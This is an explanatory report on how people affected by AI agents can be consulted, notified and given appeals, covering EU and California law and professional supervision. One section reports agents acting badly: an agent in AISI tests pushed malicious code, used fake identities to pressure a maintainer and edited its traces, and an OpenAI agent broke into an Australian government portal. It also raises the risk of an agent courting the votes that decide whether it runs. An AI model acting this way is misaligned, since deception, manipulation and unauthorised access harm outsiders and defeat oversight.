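Under Article 27 of the AI Act, some operators must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, when they use a system listed in Annex III, except in critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The assessment must describe:

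- the process in which the operator will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the categories of people and groups it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how human oversight will work;
- what the operator will do if the harm occurs, including its complaint procedure.

The operator sends the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, and updates the assessment if it considers that anything in it has changed. The operator may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases.

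Nothing on the list requires the operator to speak to affected people. Under Recital 96, which explains the article but creates no duty of its own, operators "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. A council whose agent assesses claims for housing benefit could therefore name single parents as an affected group, write down the risks to them and file the form without meeting any of them. This would barely count as informing them, although public authorities generally also have to put a summary of the findings in an EU database. Involving the single parents' representatives, as the recital suggests, would count as consultation.

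Several organisations want the assessment to go further. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU, in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), warns of a "tick box culture" and calls for real deliberation with affected groups. The Act requires the AI Office to write a questionnaire for operators, and ENNHRI (2025), a network of European human rights institutions, asked the Commission to consult the public on it. A question about whom the operator had consulted would at least show when it had consulted no one.

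The Digital Omnibus kept the fundamental rights assessment, but the amended text on EUR-Lex allows operators to refer to or copy in relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi fears that this shortcut would narrow the fundamental rights assessment to data protection risks. ECNL, which works on law for civil society, is less concerned in its *AI Omnibus* (2026). It had itself recommended cross-references, and it points out that operators must still assess the effects on fundamental rights.

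The EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes further on participation than Article 27 of the newer AI Act. It requires organisations to seek the views of the people whose data they process, or their representatives, "where appropriate", though that wording leaves plenty of room to avoid asking. An operator that consulted people properly for its data protection assessment could use the results in the assessment required by Article 27.

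Article 27 does not help the clinic's patients, because it covers only systems in Annex III and the clinic's agent for renewing blood thinners would be high-risk as a medical device. The recital names healthcare among the public services that private bodies may provide, so a private hospital that used an agent to triage emergency patients would probably have to do the assessment. The clinic may still need a data protection assessment because its agent reads medical records, and that assessment is the closest its patients come to a legal right to be consulted beforehand.

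An assessment can also go out of date quickly. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends updating it after any material change in the model, the supplier or the context, and giving affected communities enough information to test whether the safeguards work. The clinic might, for example, tell a patient panel how many renewals doctors had to reverse each month.

### Notice to workers and German works councils

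Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk system at work. This matches "informing", the third rung of Arnstein's ladder of participation, because the workers learn of the decision but get no say in it. The law firm Freshfields finds it unclear whether the article creates a separate duty, and notes that there is none for AI that isn't high-risk. The article covers workers who will be "subject to" the system, so a clinic could argue that it excludes a nurse who gives an agent its tasks, because the nurse is using the system.

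The Act leaves in place existing duties to inform or consult workers (Recital 92). These include the duty, under a 2002 EU directive, to consult employees about major changes to their work, but countries may limit the directive to businesses with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20. A clinic with four doctors could fall below both thresholds.

German law gives workers much more power. Staff can elect a works council in a workplace with at least five permanent employees. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technical equipment "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court interprets this as any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral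 chair decides. Since 2021 the law has also presumed that a works council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays.

A German clinic would very probably need its works council's agreement to use a prescription agent, because the agent's log shows how long each doctor spent on each request. The works council could withhold its agreement until the clinic promised to keep those times out of staff appraisals. This power counts as partnership on Arnstein's ladder, but it is not a veto, because a conciliation committee can impose terms that the works council dislikes.

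This power has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their private accounts, since the employer couldn't see what they did there. More important for patients, the works council represents employees, and its strongest right here concerns the monitoring of staff. It might win more time for each review, which would also protect patients, but it couldn't insist on their behalf that a doctor handle every blood thinner. German patients' organisations have a weaker position, closer to placation, because they can speak and submit proposals on the committee that decides which treatments public health insurance covers, but can't vote.

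### Public input into a model's rules

People can also try to influence the model inside an agent, long before a clinic buys the agent. The best-known attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 US adults used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Software grouped participants who voted alike, and the researchers turned statements that had support across the groups into a written set of principles.

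They then trained a model on these principles and compared it with one trained on principles written by Anthropic. The training method, Constitutional AI, has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias than the other model across nine social categories and did about as well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic later took a principle on respect for disability rights from this exercise and added it to those it used for Claude 3.

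The exercise showed that a company could build a working model from public views without an obvious loss of ability. But Anthropic only consulted the public. It chose the question, filtered the statements and decided afterwards what to adopt. People outside the United States, who also use its models, took no part.

Designers have mostly offered the same level of participation since then. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to difficult prompts, then compared their choices with its Model Spec. It found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the Model Spec, it changed some passages and declined to change others. Anthropic's staff wrote the 2026 constitution for Claude with comments from outside experts. In 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a public forum on AI agents with several companies,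 including Meta and Microsoft. Its subject was closer to the concerns of people affected by agents, but such a forum advises companies and doesn't bind them.

General rules also can't settle every question that affects a particular patient. A public vote might produce the principle that a model should be careful with people's health, but that wouldn't determine whether this clinic's agent can refuse a request at 6 p.m. on a Friday, when nobody will answer the phone until Monday.

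### Resourced Authority

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose letting a community decide whether an agent may run at all by controlling its compute, the processing power it needs. In each period, say a month, the community decides whether to release a budget of compute, and the agent stops when the budget is used up or the period ends.

The inputs are payments in a special currency that only verified human members hold. A member can spend it on authorising the agent or on halting it. For each side, the mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions c and squares the total:

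S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

In the paper's example, five supporters spend 4 units each, which gives (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent spends 36 units, which gives 6² = 36. The supporters win even though they spent only 20 units in total, because there are more of them.

With S⁺ for the supporters' total and S⁻ for the opponents', the agent runs only if:

- the operation is within limits that an outside safety process has certified;
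- S⁺ reaches a minimum, so that a few supporters can't authorise an agent that nobody else has noticed;
- S⁺ − S⁻ reaches a set margin, which is higher for starting the agent than for letting it continue.

If the margins were 50 and 20, the example's lead of 64 would start the agent. It would continue the next month with a lead of 30 but stop with a lead of 10. The gap between the margins prevents small changes in opinion from switching the agent on and off. A larger lead releases more compute, up to a safety ceiling that support cannot raise. In the proposed design, the chips themselves would not run the agent without a valid signed licence.

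If the agent isn't authorised, members get their contributions back, with a bonus for early ones. The operator also puts up a bond, which goes to people harmed by an authorised agent if an independent process confirms the harm, but only to those who had paid to halt the agent. The proofs assume that nobody who gains from the agent overall is among those harmed, which seems wrong for the clinic. A man might support the agent because it saves him a phone call each month, then have a serious bleed and receive nothing from the bond. To make operators willing to take part, the design also caps the operator's liability at the bond while it stays within the authorised limits. Patients who vote for the agent could therefore be giving up larger claims.

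The square roots create another difficulty, because a formula that stops one rich person from dominating also lets many people with little at stake outvote the few who are in danger. Suppose 200 patients with routine prescriptions each spend 1 unit in favour, while ten who take blood thinners each spend 100 units against. The supporters' total is 200² = 40,000, and the opponents' is (10 × 10)² = 10,000. The ten lose heavily even though they have spent five times as much.

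Chandra and colleagues say their mechanism best suits settings with a definable community, real disagreement, reversible effects, verifiable outcomes, and repeated work that grows with compute. They rate an agent that allocates a city's resources or maintains shared open-source software as a strong fit, one that delivers public services as a medium fit, and personal assistants and general consumer chatbots as poor fits. The clinic's patient list helps define its community, but nobody can reverse the effects of a swallowed tablet. Compute is also a poor measure of danger for the clinic's agent, because a fatal prescription renewal needs no more compute than a harmless one.

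The paper contains proofs but no experiment or deployment. Its main theorem assumes that everyone knows how much everyone else values the agent. Chandra and colleagues think the central unsolved problem is that an agent could influence the people who vote on it. The clinic's agent, which writes to patients every day, could gain their support with friendly messages without becoming any safer.

The community can refuse to let the agent run, so the mechanism looks like delegated power. But in the paper, the operator sets the minimum and the margins before voting starts. If the operator set them low enough, it could be fairly sure of the result, and the vote would be closer to consultation.

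### What the clinic's patients could decide

Suppose the agent refuses 10 of the clinic's 200 daily requests, and the clinic must decide which refusals a doctor should always make instead.

| Rung | How the clinic makes the decision |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Three patients praise the agent in a leaflet; nobody has told them it can refuse requests |
| Therapy | Patients who complain about refusals are invited to a talk on trusting technology |
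| Informing | A letter lists the reasons for which the agent refuses |
| Consultation | A survey asks which refusals should go to a doctor, and the clinic decides |
| Placation | Two patients join a committee of seven and can be outvoted |
| Partnership | The clinic and an elected patient panel must agree on the list |
| Delegated power | The panel writes the list, within a fixed amount of doctors' time |
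| Citizen control | Patients own the clinic as a cooperative and decide whether it has an agent at all |

This is a good decision to share with patients, because they know how going without their tablets affects them. If a doctor needs three minutes per case, taking over all ten refusals adds only half an hour a day. Having a doctor handle every request would take 20 times as long, so a panel needs to see how much time each option takes before it chooses.

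Patients are less able to judge which medicines an agent can renew safely. The clinic could let the panel add medicines to the list of those that need a doctor's approval but not remove any, because a mistaken removal could cause a bleed, while a mistaken addition would waste some of a doctor's time. The panel could also share in decisions about how the agent contacts people and how patients can opt out of dealing with it.

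### Token participation and missing publics

Organisations can use participation to make a decision look legitimate after they have taken it. Mona Sloane and her co-authors called this "participation-washing" in a 2020 paper on machine learning, and Arnstein made much the same complaint about city planners half a century earlier. A clinic that surveyed its patients could describe the agent as "designed with patients" even if it ignored every answer. After a serious mistake, it could point to the survey in its defence, much as it could to the doctor who clicked "approve".

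This danger exists on the lower five rungs, where the organisation keeps the final decision. Consultation can still be worthwhile there, since Anthropic and OpenAI both changed some of their rules as a result of it. The clinic could make an empty exercise harder to hide by stating beforehand what is open to change, then publishing what patients asked for and why it refused any of it. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* describes a tool with questions for developers about how their process allows for disagreement and whether participants could refuse or withdraw without harm. The clinic could answer the second question by checking whether patients who reject the agent still get their prescriptions on time.

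The people consulted may also differ from those affected. Volunteers for a patient panel tend to have free time and feel comfortable in meetings. Lawmakers have this problem too. ECNL complained that the Commission mainly invited businesses to meetings when preparing the Digital Omnibus. Chandra and colleagues accept that low or unbalanced turnout weakens their mechanism's guarantees.

Choosing a panel at random and paying its members would help, but it can still leave out the people most at risk. If 5% of patients take blood thinners, a random panel of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of them. The clinic would do better to reserve a few seats for these patients and for carers, such as the daughter who manages her father's pills. Those members would still speak from their own experience, and other patients may disagree with them.

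Consulting affected people is harder for a general-purpose agent, because its designer can't list them. This is a good reason not to ask a single panel to authorise such an agent for every use, but it matters less once an organisation gives the agent a particular job. A clinic that installs an open-source assistant has a list of its patients, and a council that installs one has a list of claimants. Designers can consult a broad public about the model's general rules and leave decisions about each job to the people that job affects.

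That division still leaves out some people. If someone's personal AI assistant sends an angry email to a landlord, or cancels a booking with a small hotel, nobody could have consulted the landlord or the hotel owner beforehand. They can only complain or appeal afterwards.

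## Notice, explanation and appeal for people affected by an agent

Even if the clinic consults patients beforehand, its agent will sometimes refuse a request it should have granted. Suppose a woman with epilepsy asks for more of her tablets at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The agent refuses because it finds no record of a check-up in the past year. She had one at the hospital in May, but someone filed the letter under "correspondence", where the agent didn't look. She gets a text message: "We can't complete your request. Please contact the practice." The practice doesn't open until Monday, she has two days of tablets left, and missing doses could bring on a seizure.

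To correct a wrongful refusal, the person affected has to find out what made the decision, learn why, and reach someone who can change it. If the refusal harms her, she may also need compensation.

### Finding out that an agent refused

The text message doesn't mention an agent. She may assume that a doctor looked at her record and had a good reason, so she may not argue.

If the clinic is in the EU, her strongest protection is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing her a medicine she needs very probably has such an effect. The law allows these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, another law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The rules for health data are stricter,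 and the clinic would need her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes decisions of this kind must tell people so, but it can do that in a privacy notice, which few patients will remember when they are refused. It doesn't have to label the refusal itself.

The AI Act adds two duties. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required designers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This would help her if she had chatted with the agent, but it is less certain to cover a one-way text. Article 26(11) requires operators to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. That would be more useful to her, but it applies only to the uses in Annex III, which do not include the clinic's agent.

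Nannini and colleagues classify agents that screen CVs and draft rejection emails as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, an employer that uses such an agent will have to tell job applicants about it, even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

A 2024 California law, AB 3030, applies to clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. According to Inside Privacy's *California Enacts Health AI Bill and Protections for Neural Data*, these messages must include a disclaimer that AI generated them and tell the patient how to contact a person. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt.

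### When a recommendation counts as a decision

The clinic might try to avoid Article 22 by having a doctor click "Confirm" on each refusal, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. But under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA wouldn't explain in detail how it had calculated the score and argued that only the bank had made a decision. If that argument had succeeded, the applicant couldn't have got an explanation from either company, because the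 bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it.

By the same reasoning, the agent's proposal to refuse could count as the decision, even if a doctor signs it. The court didn't say how strong the reliance has to be, and its case was extreme because a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The decision is presumably the doctor's if she opens the records and rejects one in five of the agent's proposed refusals, but probably not if she confirms 998 out of 1,000, each within seconds. A doctor would also agree often with a very accurate agent, so the clinic would need to show what she had read as well as how often she agreed.

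The duties in the EU's AI Act cover decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help, but the Act doesn't give people a right to have those decisions changed. The GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision, but only if the decision is solely automated. So a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after seriously considering an agent's ranking can get a notice and an explanation, but has no right of appeal under either law.

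### California's rules on firing and on clinics

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer can't use any output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law doesn't define "primarily", so the courts will probably have to decide what it means.

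According to the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the employer must also give the employee a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, and it must name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. If it emerges in a case before a court or the labour authorities that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it complied or that it didn't rely primarily on the output. This helps employees, who rarely have access to the system.

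The human check is weaker than it looks because the reviewer may corroborate the system's output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's system recommends firing a packer for being slow, when her scanner kept failing. The scanner's records would match the system's score, so a reviewer who looked no further could confirm the mistake. The statute lets the reviewer interview witnesses but doesn't require anyone to ask the packer, and it gives her no right to a second decision.

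Lawmakers narrowed the bill. The version that the governor vetoed in 2025 also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Earlier drafts of the 2026 bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let workers sue for damages themselves and obtain a copy of their last 12 months of data. The final law leaves enforcement to the labor commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). The civil penalty is $500 per violation, a very small sum for a large employer.

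According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a second law signed the same day bars clinics from using AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional. Reminders and other messages that involve no professional judgement are exempt. An agent that renewed or refused prescriptions by itself, as the invented clinic's does, would probably break this rule. The woman could complain to a licensing board, which the law relies on for enforcement, but she would still be without her tablets.

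### Reasons that reveal the mistake

A reason is useful to a person affected by an agent's decision if it lets her see what went wrong. She can answer "We found no check-up since April last year; if you have had one, tell us where" in one sentence, but "Based on your medical record and current guidelines" doesn't show her what might be wrong.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when an operator bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because of the limit to Annex III, it will help the job applicant but not the patient. The article is outside the chapter whose duties the EU postponed, but it depends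 on that chapter's definition of high risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

The patient can use the GDPR instead if the refusal was solely automated. It entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing €10 a month. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula is not enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A company also can't refuse simply by citing trade secrets, because a court or data protection authority must be able to see the disputed material and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against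 the person's right to an explanation.

Telling someone what would have changed the result suits a credit score, which comes from a fixed set of inputs. An agent chooses what to look at, and here the mistake was in the search. Even if the clinic told her only that a recent check-up would have changed the result, she could correct the mistake. But if the agent had misread a letter she didn't know existed, she would need to know which documents it had opened. The clinic should get that list from its logs, since an agent's own account of its reasoning may be wrong.

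### Reaching someone who can change the decision

On Monday the patient phones the clinic. The receptionist can see the word "refused" on the screen but can't renew a prescription, and offers her an appointment on Thursday. The clinic has a human contact, as many laws require, but her prescription still hasn't been renewed.

When the GDPR permits a solely automated decision on the basis of consent or a contract, it gives the person a right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Under the authorities' guidelines, the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. At the clinic, the reviewer should be a doctor who hears about the May check-up and looks for the letter. Preferably, this doctor should not have confirmed the refusal, since a doctor who had would need to admit her own mistake to reverse it.

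The legal deadline is much too long for this patient. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to answer a request and can extend that by two more months in complex cases. That may be tolerable for a loan, but for medicines the clinic needs its own deadline, based on how soon the patient would come to harm.

Doctors could make every refusal themselves, which at ten a day would take about half an hour. That would prevent many mistakes, but it wouldn't help on a Friday evening, when waiting for a doctor has the same effect as a refusal. The clinic could connect urgent cases to an out-of-hours doctor, who might authorise a few days' supply until someone had checked the record. A short supply makes sense for epilepsy tablets, where missing doses is the main danger, but it would be a bad rule for blood thinners, because a few tablets might harm someone with an ulcer.

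If she has a seizure on Monday and breaks her wrist, she may want compensation. The GDPR lets people claim for damage caused by an infringement, but she would have to show that the clinic broke the law and that the missed doses led to the seizure. She might also have a claim against the software company. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, but it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Both routes could take years. She would also want the clinic to change how the agent searches, because otherwise the agent may refuse her again next month.

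### How many people appeal, and how often they win

The best figures on appeals against routine refusals come from US health insurance. Many insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before paying for it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In 2024 these insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

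KFF also gives figures for traditional Medicare, a government-run programme that requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

| Programme and service | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Medicare plans, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022, all services | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
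| – ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| – certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| – certain medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

The 80.7% doesn't mean that four in five refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF points out that some requests may have lacked documents that were later supplied with the appeal. The figures also don't separate refusals that involved AI from the rest, so they can't be used to compare how often people contest an agent's decisions and a person's.

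An appeal system can leave many refusals unreviewed. Appeals reversed about 380,000 refusals by private plans, but 3.6 million others went unchallenged. If one in ten of those was wrong, they included nearly as many mistakes as the successful appeals corrected. The number of appeals also does not show where the mistakes are. In traditional Medicare, medical equipment drew the fewest appeals, but those appeals succeeded by far the most often.

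Appeal rates also vary widely between insurers. Patients of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan appealed 1.6% of refusals and those of CVS Health 19.9%. An operator may report few appeals because it made few mistakes or because it made appealing difficult.

Suppose two of the clinic agent's ten daily refusals are wrong, which adds up to 500 in a year of 250 working days. If those patients appealed at the same rate as in the private plans, they would contest about 58. Even if the doctors decided every appeal correctly, about 440 wrong refusals would stand. Patients who go without an essential medicine may well appeal more often than that, but someone who is ill, busy or unsure of the language may not appeal at all.

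Appeals also miss requests that the agent wrongly approves. The man with the ulcer got the blood thinner he asked for, so he has no reason to appeal until he bleeds. An operator that judged its agent by complaints could reduce them by making the agent approve more requests, including dangerous ones. The clinic can find some of these errors only if doctors check a random sample of all renewals and refusals. When an appeal succeeds, the clinic should look for other patients with the same problem. In the woman's case, it could search for everyone with a hospital check-up filed under "correspondence".

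### People with no relation to the operator

In July 2026 an agent pressured a person who had no way of knowing who was running it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a simulated computer network, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

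The worst episode involved an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. One agent proposed a change containing malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

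The maintainer had a power that most strangers lack, because the code couldn't enter the project without approval. But the rights described above would have been little use. The agent had made no decision about the maintainer that anyone could appeal. Data protection law might have given the maintainer a right to see what AISI held about them, but only once they knew AISI was involved. A rule that agents must identify themselves is also weak protection against one pretending to be several people, and this agent had altered some of the evidence the maintainer might have relied on.

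AISI's security team noticed the episode when it detected unusual network traffic, and AISI stopped the tests within an hour. It later worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with. This suggests that platforms can help notify affected people who don't know the operator, because a platform can link an account to other accounts and contact their users. AISI cautions that these were few events under unusual conditions, and it isn't certain how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

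In the other case, the affected outsider was the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a portal run by another, Services Australia, for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

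OpenAI attributed its delay in giving notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that weren't public, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

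Four weeks of silence wasn't justified, even though it was reasonable to check the facts first. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. Services Australia needed to know about the weakness to repair it before someone else used it. Patients, who had no dealings with OpenAI, had even less access to the facts. If their records had been exposed, they would have depended on two organisations to tell them.

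### Collective remedies and incident reports

Individual appeal works best for someone who knows about a decision and can wait for the answer, while a collective claim can also reach people who never complained. Both were used against Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which automatically averaged people's annual income to claim back welfare payments. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government accepted each ruling for that case but continued the scheme. It didn't stop relying on averaging alone until late 2019, as a test case reached the Federal Court. A class action for hundreds of thousands of people was later settled, and the settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts.

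EU law similarly lets consumer organisations bring representative actions over breaches of the GDPR, and the AI Act extends this to breaches of its own rules. Such cases are slow, and they suit repeated faults better than one-offs such as an angry email to one landlord, where there is no group to represent. If the clinic's agent refused 300 patients because of misfiled letters, a group could show a pattern that no single patient would see.

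In the United States, families of UnitedHealth patients filed a proposed class action in 2023, alleging that the insurer used an algorithm to cut off nursing care, knowing that very few people would appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In 2025, a judge allowed part of the case to proceed. If the allegation is right, the refusals were profitable partly because so few people appealed.

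An incident report is the most useful of the three for strangers because it doesn't depend on the affected person noticing anything. But it compensates nobody, and it often goes to a regulator instead of the people affected. The AI Act will require designers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities, generally within 15 days. California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Neither rule would necessarily have alerted Services Australia. A duty to warn the affected organisation directly would fill that gap, if the warning went to someone expected to read it that day.

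Even a strict reporting deadline starts only when somebody notices the breach. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the authorities. If a similar limit had applied to OpenAI's warning, starting on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the agent broke in.

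## How licensed professions supervise delegated work

If a trainee doctor had refused the woman her epilepsy tablets, a fully qualified doctor would have been responsible for supervising the decision, and she could have complained about either doctor to a licensing board. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and stockbrokers have long delegated work to people with less training or authority. In the United States, the rules on how closely they must supervise that work vary widely between professions.

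### What a licence does

A licence is official permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids. To get one, applicants usually have to study, pass examinations and, in some professions, practise under supervision. An American civil engineer, for example, typically passes one examination, works about four years under licensed engineers and then passes another. Only licence holders may, for example, prescribe a blood thinner, represent someone else at a trial or certify the plans for a bridge.

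A licence also makes its holder personally answerable. A client can sue a careless lawyer as well as the firm, and a licensing board can suspend or revoke the lawyer's licence, which may end a career. Professionals owe their clients certain duties, such as keeping their secrets, but they also have duties that protect people who never hired them. A lawyer may not knowingly mislead a court, and an engineer must put public safety first even if the client wants a cheaper design.

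Stockbrokers fit this description less well. They pass examinations and register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which can fine or bar them. But their firms bear most of the duty to supervise them.

### Medicine: more freedom in steps

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets the rules for US programmes that train residents, doctors who have finished medical school and are learning a specialty. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) defines three levels of supervision by a fully qualified doctor, usually called the attending physician:

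- Under direct supervision, the supervisor is in the room for the key parts of the patient's visit or, where the specialty allows it, monitors the care live from elsewhere.
- Under indirect supervision, she isn't watching but is immediately available to advise the trainee or to come and supervise directly.
- Under oversight, she is available to review the care afterwards and give feedback. The word is much narrower here than in "human oversight" of AI.

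Suppose a trainee handles repeat prescriptions. First-year trainees must start under direct supervision, so his supervising doctor would sit beside him as he read the hospital letters. Later she might work next door and expect him to knock if he was unsure, and eventually she might review his renewals in the evening. The level of supervision also depends on the patient, so she could review his blood pressure renewals afterwards but still sit with him when a patient takes a blood thinner.

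Trainees can't give themselves more authority. Their teachers must evaluate them at the end of each assignment, and at least every three months during long ones. The programme must use several kinds of evaluator, such as colleagues and patients. A committee with at least three teaching staff reviews the results twice a year against "Milestones", which describe the stages of progress in each specialty. The programme director and teaching staff then decide how much authority each trainee gets. Each supervisor must also work with trainees long enough to judge their skills.

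Trainees must know the limits of their authority, and the programme must set out when they must contact their supervisor. The University of Minnesota's *Supervision Policy*, for example, includes a "When to Call the Attending" card for surgical trainees in intensive care. The attending physician is ultimately responsible for the patient, but ACGME holds that every doctor involved shares the responsibility.

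### Entrusting one task at a time

A trainee may be ready to work alone on one task but not on another. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed that supervisors judge readiness separately for each "entrustable professional activity", a unit of work they can hand over once they trust the trainee to do it. The usual scale has five levels: the trainee only observes, acts under direct supervision, acts with help available, acts alone, or supervises others. In 2023 the American Board of Surgery introduced such activities for trainees in general surgery, including the care of patients with gallbladder disease.

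Entrustment requires a supervisor to predict whether a trainee can safely handle the next patient, who may have a complication that the last ten didn't. Supervisors and trainees often judge this differently. *Micromanagement During Clinical Supervision*, a review of excessive supervision, cites surveys in which trainees tended to want less supervision than their attending physicians wanted to give.

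Full independence can take years. At Royal Papworth Hospital in Cambridge, England, trainee heart surgeons usually operate without direct supervision only in the last months of their training, according to *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes* (Kumar, Rao and colleagues, 2026). By then they have typically trained in heart surgery for at least six years and led more than 150 operations under direct supervision by a consultant, the British equivalent of an attending physician.

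### Law: reasonable efforts

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only in states that have adopted them. Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers help from nonlawyers, such as paralegals. Both rules impose duties on a firm's managers and on direct supervisors. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires managers to make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that give "reasonable assurance" of proper conduct. It also requires a lawyer who directly supervises an assistant to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the assistant's conduct is compatible with a lawyer's duties.

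Suppose a paralegal records the deadline for an appeal as 30 days when it is 21, and the client loses the right to appeal. The firm's managers would have to show that it had a sensible system, such as a second person checking every deadline. The supervising lawyer would have to show that she had taken reasonable care to instruct the paralegal and check his work. If they had all done this, none of them would have broken Rule 5.3, though the client could still sue for negligence.

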